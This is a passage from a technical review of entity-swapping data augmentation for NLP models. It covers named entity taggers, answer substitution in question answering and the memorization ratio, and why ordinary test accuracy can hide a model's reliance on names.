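| IDiag | LSTM | +6.8 | +4.0 | +6.0 | +5.1 | +3.9 |
| IDiag | BERT | +9.6 | +4.7 | +4.2 | +3.7 | +4.0 |
| CLUENER | LSTM | +3.5 | +5.2 | +4.0 | +4.9 | +3.8 |
| CLUENER | BERT | +4.6 | +4.7 | +6.0 | +3.7 | +3.9 |

Two cells are empty because the published CNER figures for BERT are identical to the IDiag ones, which is almost certainly a copying error.

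These gains are large for an edit that takes so little work. On IDiag, both models did better with 300 examples and their swapped copies than with 500 examples and no copies. But the LSTM was still a poor tagger with 100 examples from CLUENER, where it improved only from 7.8 to 11.3.

#### More reliance on names

Zeng and colleagues also measured whether the taggers depended more on names or on context. They blanked out one and then the other in the test sentences and compared the resulting changes in F1. The score on the full text cancels, so their index comes down to

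$$\text{RI}=F_{\text{names only}}-F_{\text{context only}}$$

A positive value means that the names contribute more than the context. Without augmentation, the index was positive for both models on all three datasets. On IDiag, BERT's score fell by 0.04 (on a scale from 0 to 1) without the context and by 0.76 without the names, so its index was 0.72. After augmentation, the index rose in most cases.

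So the swaps mostly made the taggers rely more on names. This fits the counts, since a same-type swap repeats the same names, with the same types, in more contexts. A higher F1 on a small dataset is therefore no evidence that a tagger has learned to use context better. *Counterfactual Generator* is inconsistent about names, since its abstract places the genuine correlations mainly in them, while its conclusion places the spurious ones there.

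The index probably overstates how much the names contribute, because blanking out the context leaves only the names visible and so reveals exactly where they are. CNER and IDiag have only one entity type, so a tagger could score perfectly on them by labelling everything that isn't blank. The rise after augmentation is harder to dismiss, because the same flaw affects the measurements before and after it.

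#### A filter that keeps the easy cases

Less obviously, the third step can also discard correctly labelled copies that would show the tagger its mistakes. In one example, a sentence praises the roads, canyons and wildflowers of Mount Rainier National Park. The filter accepted a copy about Fraser Island and rejected one about Kiyomizu Temple. Zeng and colleagues explain that a temple has no canyons, so the second copy violates common sense. But the filter only checks whether the tagger recognised the name. The temple is a scenic spot, as the label requires, so the rejected copy was correctly labelled.

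The filter therefore removes valid copies along with bad ones, especially the most instructive valid copies. It may also encourage reliance on names. The new names come from the same examples that trained the filtering tagger, so a copy will often pass because the name is familiar, whatever the context. Zeng and colleagues didn't test the method without the filter, so it's unclear whether the filter helped. Having a person or a stronger language model review the rejected copies would keep some of the difficult ones.

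### How quickly the gains disappear

Dai and Adel varied the size of the training set much more. They replaced names in materials science papers and patient reports with others of the same type, and trained a recurrent network and SciBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on scientific articles. The full training sets have 1,901 and 13,868 sentences. The table gives the change in F1, averaged over five runs.

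| Dataset | Model | 50 sentences | 150 | 500 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science | Recurrent | +7.6 | +2.4 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| Materials science | SciBERT | +2.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Patient reports | Recurrent | +8.8 | +2.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Patient reports | SciBERT | +5.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | 0.0 |

The benefit was largest with 50 sentences and almost disappeared with the full data. It was also smaller for the pretrained model, which starts with more information about the language.

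Even the early gains may have little to do with names. Dai and Adel also tried replacing random words with others that had the same tag, which produced nonsense such as "L. One not complain of headache he any interatrial neurological current". Averaged over all the datasets and training set sizes, this raised F1 by 2.6 points for the recurrent network and 1.0 for SciBERT, while replacing whole names raised it by 2.9 and 1.2. Most of the benefit seems to come from varying a small training set, which makes it harder for the model to memorise whole sentences.

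### Making the name less reliable

Lin and colleagues tried to repair the weakness they had found in RoBERTa. One method was to replace names with others of the same type from the training set. Another was to replace every letter in a name with a random one, while keeping the capitalization and leaving common words such as "of" unchanged.

| Training data | Original test | New names | New contexts | Both |
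|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |
| With same-type swaps | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 | 59.1 |
| With scrambled names | 92.6 | 66.3 | 86.4 | 60.0 |

New names had lowered the tagger's score by 29 points, and the swaps recovered only 1.3 of them. Scrambling recovered 2.9 and didn't lower the score on the original test. Its larger gain is consistent with its replacement pool, since scrambling supplies names the tagger has never seen. Both gains are small, though, and neither method helped with new contexts.

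Ghaddar and colleagues had more success with entity masking. They added copies of training sentences in which a mask token replaced the name, but only where at least three ordinary words came directly before or after it. With the standard news data, BERT's score on their difficult Wikipedia sentences rose from 75.6 to 82.9, and its score on the ordinary test barely changed (92.8 and 92.9). With a second, larger training set, the gain was only 1.9 points. Masking every name badly lowered accuracy in relation extraction, but here the tagger still trained on the original sentences, and most of the masked ones probably contained enough context to identify the name's type.

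A third approach, from Ghaddar and colleagues, makes the name misleading during training. It picks a false type for most of the names that have enough context and adds a learned vector that makes the name's representation look like that type, but still trains the tagger to predict the true one. The tagger therefore does better if it uses the context. This raised the score on the difficult sentences to about 86 with either training set. Combining it with masking and with freezing the lower half of BERT raised the scores to 89.7 and 88.8, again with almost no change on ordinary text.

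### Matching the name to the sentence

Two names of the same type aren't always interchangeable. *Entity-to-Text based Data Augmentation for various Named Entity Recognition Tasks* (2022) gives an example in which "EU's German wing" becomes "EU's World War Two wing", because the dataset puts both names in its miscellaneous category.

In Urdu, Shahmukhi (a written form of Punjabi) and Sindhi, verbs agree with a person's gender, so replacing a woman's name with a man's can also make the sentence ungrammatical. Ehsan and Solorio (2025) worked on these three languages and Pashto in *Enhancing NER Performance in Low-Resource Pakistani Languages using Cross-Lingual Data Augmentation*. In 100 sampled sentences, they found 32 agreement errors and three sensitive religious names, which can make an edited sentence offensive.

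They compared random swaps with two alternatives. In one, LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta, rewrote the names, given three examples. In the other, a program grouped similar names, for example into masculine and feminine names, and replaced each name with another from its group. The program then kept the copies that an existing tagger labelled best, so it favoured easy cases, as the filter of Zeng and colleagues did. The table gives F1 for Glot500, a multilingual model, after training on 100 sentences in one language.

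| Training data | Urdu | Shahmukhi | Sindhi | Pashto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.9 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 32.9 |
| With names written by LLaMA3 | 77.1 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 45.7 |
| With random swaps | 74.9 | 58.4 | 64.7 | 45.8 |
| With matched swaps | 76.6 | 60.8 | 65.6 | 48.5 |

LLaMA3 did best in Urdu, probably its strongest language, but made the tagger worse in Shahmukhi and Sindhi. In Shahmukhi, it often changed a name's type, which made the copied label wrong. A current model would probably do better.

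Matching often improved only slightly on random swaps. When Ehsan and Solorio trained XLM-RoBERTa on all the data in all four languages, random swaps raised F1 from 86.7 to 88.4 in Sindhi and from 86.5 to 88.0 in Pashto, and matching added another 0.2 and 0.3 points. In Shahmukhi, random swaps gained 3.5 points and matching added another 2.1. In Urdu, neither method improved on the original data. The Pashto test has only 100 sentences, so small differences there mean little. Many ungrammatical verbs seem to do a tagger little harm, but a dataset meant for others to use should still avoid offensive sentences.

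Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, examined the fit of replacement names in 35 languages while building a tagger that finds personal information to remove. Reviewers accepted 97 of 140 names drawn at random from those of the same language and type, and 107 of 140 drawn from similar contexts. They accepted only 58 to 63 of the names that small models spelled out letter by letter. The advantage of matching the context could be due to chance, but reviewers rejected about three in ten of the random draws as poor fits.

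These reviews did not measure how the names affect a tagger. In a separate experiment, Graehl trained two taggers on the same data for 16,000 steps, one with the original text and one with organisation names replaced half the time by organisations from elsewhere in the data. With the replacements, F1 on organisations fell from 75.1 to 68.2, with more false positives and more errors at the edges of names. When Graehl trained an existing tagger for 1,000 more steps, the replacements made no clear difference to overall performance. The tagger labelled 23 more spans as organisations, but only five more were correct.

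This is the clearest evidence that same-type swaps can hurt a tagger with plenty of training data, at least for organisations, whose names are hard to exchange because a bank can't replace a newspaper in most sentences. However, Graehl measured the effect on ordinary text, and says it is an open question whether the tagger can find names that are unusual for the surrounding language. The swaps might have helped on a test like that of Agarwal and colleagues.

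A replacement program can also cause a tagger to learn new errors. Part of Graehl's earlier training data came from translated text with generated names, and the replacement program usually put the given name first, even in Korean, where the surname comes first. The resulting tagger labelled 65 of 79 Korean surnames as given names. Correcting the order in Chinese, Japanese and Korean raised average F1 across seven languages by 1.4 to 1.9 points in three runs.

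Labelling more real text has also become cheap. Graehl estimates that having a GPT-6 model annotate nearly 50,000 additional texts would cost about $53. In 2020, swapping names was an attractive way to get more training data from a few hundred labelled sentences. It now makes most sense for languages that large models handle badly, or for confidential records that a hospital can't send to an outside provider.

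## Question answering, where the name may be the answer

A tagger's label always belongs to the name, but in question answering the name is the answer to only some questions. Suppose a passage reads, "Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon in July 1969, and Buzz Aldrin followed him," and an editor replaces Neil Armstrong with Daniel Osei.

| Edit | Question after the edit | Answer before | Answer after |
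|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent renaming | When did Daniel Osei step onto the Moon? | July 1969 | July 1969 |
| Answer substitution | Whom did Buzz Aldrin follow onto the Moon? | Neil Armstrong | Daniel Osei |

Consistent renaming changes a name in both the question and the passage and keeps the label fixed. If Armstrong's name were changed in the passage but not in the question, the passage would no longer answer the question. Answer substitution replaces the answer itself, so a model that remembers the Moon landing may give the old answer.

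Extractive models answer a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in the passage. The label is a position, so it stays the same when Osei replaces Armstrong. Once "Armstrong" is gone from the passage, an extractive model can't give it as the answer, but a generative model still can, because it writes its answer word by word.

### Numbered markers instead of names

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind built a reading test from CNN and Daily Mail articles that came with bullet-point summaries. They removed an entity from a bullet point, and the model had to use the article to identify it. But a model could often guess the answer without reading the article. For example, if a Daily Mail bullet point said that saccharin might help beat something, "cancer" was a likely answer.

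The researchers therefore replaced each entity with a numbered marker, such as "entity6", in both the article and the bullet point, and shuffled the numbers between examples. Without shuffling, a model could have learned facts about a marker that always stood for Barack Obama, just as it could about his name.

This closed one shortcut but left others. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, built a classifier from a few hand-designed features that answered 67.9% of the CNN questions correctly, more than any earlier single neural network. Its most useful feature checked whether the words beside the gap also appeared beside a candidate in the article. Their own neural network reached 73.6%, and they doubted models could get much further. Many of the remaining questions were unclear because the program had grouped mentions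 wrongly or the text made too little sense without names.

### Renaming with real names

*On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses readable names and changes them only in the test data. Its program finds questions whose answer is a person, organisation or place, then replaces that name throughout the passage, question and answer. The new names are other answers from the same test set, real names from databases, or random letters. The models are extractive, meaning they select their answer from the passage, and the correct answer stays in the same place after renaming.

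The table gives BERT's exact match, the percentage of its answers that are identical to a correct one.

| Names in the test | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| From the same test set | 78.7 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| From databases | 78.8 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random letters | 76.9 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

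BERT lost far more on SearchQA and TriviaQA. People marked the answers in the other three datasets, but for these two a program selected passages that contained the answer without checking that they supported it. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such passages learns to rely on names, for example by choosing the novelist Jack Higgins whenever a question asks for an author.

However, the same flaw affects the test. If a passage mentions Higgins without saying that he wrote the book, a well-read person could still identify him as the author, but not after random letters have replaced his name. Some of the 48-point fall on TriviaQA therefore probably comes from questions that the edit made unanswerable. The falls of 4 to 11 points on the human-marked datasets are a better guide to how much BERT relied on names.

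Pretraining made a large difference. RoBERTa and SpanBERT scored almost the same on the original TriviaQA questions (78.6 and 79.1), but with random letters RoBERTa scored 35.6 and SpanBERT 51.9. SpanBERT is pretrained to restore hidden stretches of several words. Yan and colleagues continued this pretraining for 8,000 steps, hiding whole entity names. SpanBERT's score with random letters on TriviaQA then rose from 51.9 to 55.5, and its score with database names on SearchQA rose from 57.9 to 59.3. Its score on the original SQuAD questions fell from 86.8 to 86.0. Hiding entity names seems to have helped a little, but some of the gains were too small to rule out chance.

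A small average change can also hide larger changes in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Siro and Ajayi, 2023) puts African names into the questions, passages and answers of SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Exact match for the large version of BERT fell by only 1.5 points overall, but it fell by 7.9 points on answerable questions and rose by 4.8 on unanswerable ones, because BERT more often predicted that there was no answer. All three large models tested lost slightly more than their smaller versions, although Siro and Ajayi describe large models as more robust than small ones.

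### Renaming in recent models

Current models handle unfamiliar names much better than earlier ones, but renaming still lowers their accuracy. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people, places, companies, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics with invented ones. Rules kept each text coherent; for example, the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real entities and 92.3% with the invented ones, a small fall in accuracy but nearly 80% more errors.

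The researchers separated questions whose answer changed from those whose answer stayed the same. On reasoning questions with changed answers, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. With unchanged answers, the results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse.

However, the real-world answer made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to the reasoning questions with changed answers. Familiar entities seem to make a text easier for a model to reason about, even when it doesn't repeat a memorised answer. Tighidet and colleagues also tested replacing only some of the entities. Accuracy fell as the share of invented entities rose to about half, then partly recovered. A text that is half about the Apollo programme probably conflicts more with what the model has memorised than one in which every name is new.

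Training on a task can make a model less sensitive to names than larger models without that training. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tested this by renaming the characters throughout 508 multiple-choice questions about mock politeness. A model trained for the task kept its accuracy, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Qwen3.8 models and the untrained base model lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average.

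### Memory against the passage

Longpre and colleagues designed answer substitution to make a passage conflict with a model's memory. They used four kinds of replacement, illustrated here with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" They rated 80 to 100 examples of each kind themselves. An edit counted as correct if a person who read the new passage chose the new name as the answer.

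| Substitution | Source of the new name | Example | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Alias | Other names for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Popularity | Same type, chosen by Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Corpus | Answers of the same type in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | Answers of a different type | The United Nations | 16% | – |

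After corpus substitution, readers disagreed with nearly one in five of the new labels, about twice the rate for the original text. This rate is tolerable for measuring average behaviour but would put many wrong labels into training data.

To measure reliance on memory, they took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the answer in the passage. If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model still gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

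$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

In one test, a version of the generative model T5 gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47%, so the ratio was 17/64, or about 27%. The ratio excludes the remaining 36% of answers, which is a serious omission because a model can have a low ratio and still answer badly. When Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these answers, almost half were made up. For example, after the text was edited to give "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the model answered "the oiled bird".

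Larger models relied more on memory. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

Besides size, the passages used in training also affect memorization. If a training passage doesn't contain the answer, the model can only learn to produce it from memory. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with a T5-based model that can read many passages at once. When the model was trained with one passage per question, which contained the answer 48.5% of the time, the memorization ratio was 14.1%. With 100 passages, at least one of which contained the answer 88.7% of the time, the ratio fell to 3.6%. But when the edit changed only some of the passages, so that they disagreed, the model preferred the answer that matched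 its memory.

The ratio also depends on the wording of the question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models and found that models still tend to favour memory more when they are larger or when the entity is more common. Yet rewording the question could change how often a model gave the remembered answer by as much as 95 percentage points. A ratio measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave with another.

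### Training on substituted answers

Ordinary training data does little to teach a model to rely on the passage, because the passage usually agrees with the model's memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds that fine-tuning on answers a model has already memorized can strengthen its reliance on memory. Replacing the answer in the passage with a different one makes the passage and the model's memory disagree.

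Longpre and colleagues kept all the Natural Questions training examples and added a corpus-substituted copy of each one whose retrieved passage contained the answer. The copies amounted to 25% of the original training set. The table shows the memorization ratio and the exact match on unedited questions before and after adding the copies.

| Test questions | Memorization ratio | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
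| Training questions | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New questions, answers seen in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New questions, answers not seen in training | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA, a dataset of news questions | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The gains of 4 and 7 points are the paper's main evidence of better generalization. Its introduction describes them as gains in F1, but the detailed results report them as exact match. The only loss was 6.0 points (the paper misprints this as 5.0) on the training questions, where a model that memorizes less should do worse. On new questions with familiar answers, exact match rose slightly.

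It's less clear why accuracy improved. The largest gain, 7 points, was on questions with unseen answers, but the memorization ratio there was already only 1.5%, so reducing it can hardly explain the gain. The model may have been giving wrong answers that it remembered from other questions, which the ratio doesn't measure. Or the copies may have helped because their passages always contained the answer. If half of the original passages did, adding the copies would raise the share to 60%. Training on the same number of unedited copies would have separated these explanations, but the researchers didn't report doing so.

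Wang, Mo and colleagues later found a similar benefit for SpanBERT on substituted questions, in the reading comprehension experiment that also tested blurred names. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) tested answer substitution while training small T5 and Qwen2.5 models to imitate larger ones, using only 16 to 256 examples. GPT-4o-mini chose a new answer of the same type and edited the passage to support it. Half of the examples were originals and half were their edited copies, so the total number was the same as in ordinary training.

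| Test questions | T5, ordinary | T5, with copies | Qwen2.5, ordinary | Qwen2.5, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as training | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Other datasets | 53.4 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Substituted answers | 66.7 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 53.6 |

These F1 scores suggest that, on average, adding copies helps more than adding the same number of originals. But the comparison is biased towards the copies, because ordinary training used the questions on which the larger model was least certain, and Kehelella and Dutta had found that such questions make poor training examples. A random selection of originals might have done better.

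Their filter also deserves attention. For a question $q$, an edited passage $c'$ and a new answer $a'$, it computes

$$\text{CFD}=\frac{L(a'\mid q,c')\,/\,L(a'\mid q)}{F_1+\delta}$$

$L$ is the larger model's loss on the new answer, $F_1$ measures how closely the model's answer matches $a'$, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program keeps a copy if the score is low, which means the passage makes the new answer much more likely and the larger model gives that answer. This removes many failed edits, but like the filter that Zeng and colleagues used for tagging, it can also remove valid copies that the larger model gets wrong, including those where it answers from memory instead of from the passage.

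### A dataset of 99,094 substituted answers

Many systems now search for documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built training data to make such systems follow the documents. They started with 174,640 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA. Their program matched answers to named entities and replaced them with others of the same type from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers, which produced 99,094 examples.

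Six filters check that:

- the new name appears in the edited passage
- the passage has changed
- the passage has at least 50 characters
- the new name was not already in the original passage
- the old name occurred no more than ten times
- the new name has at least two characters

All 200 examples in an automatic audit passed, but this is weak evidence of quality. The audit covered only SQuAD and checked that the new name was present, the old one was gone, the passage had changed and its length was reasonable. The replacement procedure and filters already guarantee most of this. Neither the filters nor the audit tests whether a reader would give the new answer.

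The published examples show why that matters. In one, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the passage also mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". In another, the correct answer is supposed to change from the Maldives to Sri Lanka, but the printed passage still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives. The program also leaves shortened names unchanged. If it replaces "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" with "Kiyomori", a later mention of "Bernadette" stays in the text and may still support the old answer.

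Ju and colleagues don't train a model on the data in *Faithfulness-QA*, so the paper doesn't show that its examples make a model more faithful to documents. Anyone who uses the dataset should first have people answer a sample of its questions from the edited passages, as Longpre and colleagues did.

### When the passage is wrong

In substituted training data, the passage is always right when it conflicts with the model's memory. A model that fits this data perfectly will also follow a passage that is outdated, mistaken or planted by an attacker. Before training on substitutions, T5 had some protection against absurd passages. When a name or place replaced a date or number, the memorization ratio was at least 83% on questions similar to those in training. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this could make models partly robust to misinformation. They didn't report whether the protection survived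 training on substitutions.

Later work gives reasons for concern. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned models on questions with false premises. The models quickly learned to repeat whichever entity the premise mentioned, replacing one shortcut with another. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) deliberately trained models to accept false facts placed between special tags. When challenged on a false fact, the original model stuck to it in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained models did so in 47% to 55%.

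The same training may have affected statements outside the tags. For untagged false statements, a measure of how strongly a model internally represents a statement as false fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Fine-tuning could also have made the measure less accurate, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had become more likely to accept falsehoods in general. This training also taught models to accept falsehoods much more directly than answer substitution does.

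Whether to accept the risk depends on where the passages come from. Suppose a model's memory conflicts with the passage in 100 cases, and the passage is right in 90 of them because it is more recent. A model that always follows the passage gets 90 answers right. If the passages instead come from a website that anyone can edit, and only 40 are right, the model gets 40. Answer substitution therefore suits a system that reads a company's own up-to-date manuals much better than one that searches the whole web.

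As an alternative, *DisentQA* (2022) trained models to give two answers, one from memory and one from the passage, so that users can see when they differ. The separation was incomplete, since the answer from memory still changed with the passage. *When Context Misleads* (2026) instead adjusts how the model generates its answer according to what the user wants. If the user asks what the document says, the method follows the document even when it is false, and if the user wants the truth, it gives misleading passages less weight.

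Training data could make the same distinction. A question that begins "According to the passage" would take the substituted answer as its label, while a question about the real world would keep the original answer even when the passage had changed. The Moon passage would then produce two training examples, one with the answer "Daniel Osei" and the other with "Neil Armstrong".

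## Why ordinary test accuracy stays the same, falls or rises

Training on swapped names has left in-distribution accuracy unchanged in some experiments, lowered it in others and occasionally raised it. None of these outcomes reliably indicates whether the model still relies on names, as a simple calculation shows.

### What a name is worth

Suppose half of all reviews are positive and each review contains two clues to its label. An actor's name points to the correct label 90% of the time, and the rest of the text (the context) does so 85% of the time. For a given label, errors in the two clues are independent.

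When the name and the context point to different labels, the best classifier follows the name, because the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the name and about 5.7 to 1 in favour of the context. It is therefore right in 90% of reviews. A classifier that ignores the name is right in 85%, so giving up the shortcut lowers accuracy by 5 points. But if the link between names and labels reverses, the accuracy of the classifier that follows the name falls to 10%, while the other's stays at 85%.

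Now suppose that only 1% of reviews contain such a name. Ignoring it still lowers accuracy by 5 points on those reviews, but by only 0.05 points overall. In a test set of 25,000 reviews, that is about 12 extra errors, a difference that retraining with another random seed could easily produce.

The name can also be common but redundant. If the context is right 97% of the time, the odds that it is right are about 32 to 1, so it always outweighs the name. Both classifiers therefore get 97%, whichever label the names are associated with. Real datasets probably contain a mix of clear and vague reviews, as in the last row of the table.

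| Situation | Name used, ordinary test | Name used, link reversed | Name ignored, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every review has a name, context right 85% of the time | 90% | 10% | 85% |
| The same, but only 1% of reviews have a name | 85.05% | 84.25% | 85% |
| Every review has a name, context right 97% of the time | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Every review has a name, half the contexts right 85% of the time and half 97% | 93.5% | 53.5% | 91% |

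If ordinary test accuracy doesn't change after the swaps, the shortcut may have been rare or redundant, or the swaps may have failed and left the model relying on the name as much as before. A rare shortcut leaves much to repair, unlike a redundant one, because the model still gets 90% of the affected reviews wrong when the name misleads. Researchers need a test with misleading names to tell these cases apart. Accuracy on that test rises if the swaps repaired a rare shortcut, was already high if the shortcut was redundant, and stays low if the swaps failed.

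The shortcut that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in GPT-2 was rare, with a planted name in only 0.3% of the training reviews. A helpful name raised accuracy by about 15 points, and a misleading name lowered it by about 33. But in an ordinary test set with the same frequency of names, the names would have added only about 0.05 points.

### How much the context can do alone

How much accuracy a model loses by giving up a common shortcut depends on how well the context predicts the label. Matton and colleagues tested their models on data with the same shortcut as in training, data with no shortcut and data with the shortcut reversed. The table gives AUROC averaged over six models, each trained once.

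| Task | Training data | Same shortcut | No shortcut | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney or paralegal | With shortcut | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| Attorney or paralegal | Balanced | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |
| Mathematics solutions | With shortcut | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
| Mathematics solutions | Balanced | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.688 |

Balanced training lowered accuracy by 0.03 on the biographies and 0.25 on the mathematics solutions when the test had the same shortcut as the training data. A biography usually contains plenty of evidence about a person's job, but a small model can't easily tell whether a mathematics solution is right. Classifying the solutions by the user's opinion alone would give an accuracy of 0.95 on that test, so the shortcut-trained models gained almost nothing from the mathematics. Some of the 0.25 drop may be due to the training method, since the drop was only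 0.18 for models that learned to predict just the labels.

Models can get a high ordinary test score from a shortcut without being fine-tuned on it. Before any fine-tuning, the same models scored 0.948 at marking mathematics solutions when the user's opinion was usually right and 0.549 when it carried no information. Someone who saw only the higher score would think the models were good at marking mathematics.

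Grunenwald and colleagues varied the strength of the context more directly. They trained classifiers to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, then tested them on biographies with the gender link fully reversed. Accuracy averaged 28.3% for five pairs of similar professions and 58.4% for five pairs of dissimilar ones. It ranged from 8.4% for attorneys and paralegals to 77.3% for rappers and paralegals. As in the calculation, the classifiers relied less on gender when the rest of the biography made the answer clearer. These figures exaggerate how much the classifiers would normally rely on gender, because the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to make the professions harder to learn.

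Film reviews may often contain redundant evidence of sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava found eight words or patterns that predicted sentiment on IMDB and occurred often enough to test. Editing each one out while preserving the review's sentiment had almost no effect on BERT's predictions. Two attempts to remove the supposed shortcuts then changed accuracy from 92.07% to 91.85% and 92.04%, in a single run. The paper argues that these words are genuine expressions of sentiment, but that doesn't quite explain the result, because a classifier should rely on genuine evidence. It seems more likely that the reviews still contained enough other evidence of the same opinion.

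### Giving up an unstable clue

Grunenwald and colleagues also tried to make a classifier ignore planted actor names without editing any reviews. They used invariant risk minimization (IRM), which adds a penalty that discourages a model from using features whose link to the label changes between parts of the training data, called environments. The planted names agreed with the label 100% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other.

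Training minimises

$$\sum_{e}\left[R_e(f)+\kappa\left(\left.\frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score for a review, $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. The number $w$ multiplies every score, so raising it makes the classifier more confident. If the derivative isn't zero, the classifier could reduce its loss in that environment by becoming more or less confident.

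A classifier that relies on the name can't have the right confidence in both environments, because the right confidence is 100% in one and 85% in the other. Words of praise mean the same in both, so using them causes no such conflict. With a large enough $\kappa$, the training objective is lowest when the classifier gives the name little weight.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with $\kappa=100$, averaged over three runs.

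| Test reviews | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| Original actor | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Helpful planted name | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Misleading planted name | 57.4 | 67.1 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on ordinary data and raised it by 9.7 points when the name was misleading. The trade-off in the calculation, where the model gives up a usually helpful name, can explain only a small part of the loss. Planted names appeared in 5% of the reviews and were helpful in 92.5% of those. Using them would raise average accuracy on those reviews from about 76% to 85%, or by about 0.4 points over all reviews.

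The other 1.8 points were probably lost because the classifier got worse at using the context. Accuracy also fell by 4.3 points on reviews with their original actors, where the classifier had no planted name to rely on. Entity replacement leaves the rest of the text unchanged and might avoid some of this loss, but Grunenwald and colleagues didn't compare the two methods.

A weaker penalty ($\kappa=10$) slightly raised accuracy over the original, helpful and misleading versions combined, from 73.9% to 74.5%, and lowered the ACAC from 18.6 to 14.6. However, combined accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the name, because gains from helpful names offset losses from misleading ones. Ordinary training beat the strongest penalty by 3.5 points on combined accuracy, even though it was almost 10 points worse with misleading names.

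In nine other experiments, the researchers planted neutral words or selected the training texts so that a feature predicted the label. The penalty lowered in-distribution accuracy every time, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and raised accuracy under reversal by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The size of the drop did not reliably predict the size of the gain. In two experiments on film plots, in-distribution accuracy fell by 2.2 points, but accuracy under reversal rose by 6.9 points in one and 58.1 in the other.

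The penalty works only if the shortcut's strength varies between environments. If an actor's films are equally popular in every part of the training data, the penalty won't discourage the model from relying on the actor's name. Entity replacement doesn't need this variation, but someone has to decide which names to change.

Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar trade-off in toxic comment detection when they retrained only a network's last layer on balanced groups. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identity groups. BERT's average accuracy, which is what an ordinary test reports, fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, while accuracy in the worst of the 16 categories rose from 59.0% to 71.8%.

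### Losses with no benefit

Accuracy can also fall because the repair damages the model or the new data is bad. In another experiment, Ravuru and Srivastava tested a method that erases shortcut features from BERT's internal representations. It lowered ordinary accuracy on natural language inference by about 15 points, and they judged it ineffective for that task.

Bad edits can have a milder version of this effect. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models make small edits to texts that changed the models' own predictions, mainly to explain those predictions. They then used the edited texts and their new labels to fine-tune Gemma 3, Google's open 12-billion-parameter model. The tasks were to identify the topic of a sentence or a Bible verse in seven languages. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

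| Training data | Sentences | Bible verses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5 | 76.9 |
| With copies from simple prompting | 91.8 | 75.2 |
| With copies from the improved generator | 93.1 | 77.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps only if the edits are good enough. The direction of this effect is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 111 verses in seven languages, or 777 predictions. The improved generator led to three more correct predictions, and the simple prompts led to 13 fewer. The seven versions of each verse are translations of one another, so the predictions aren't independent.

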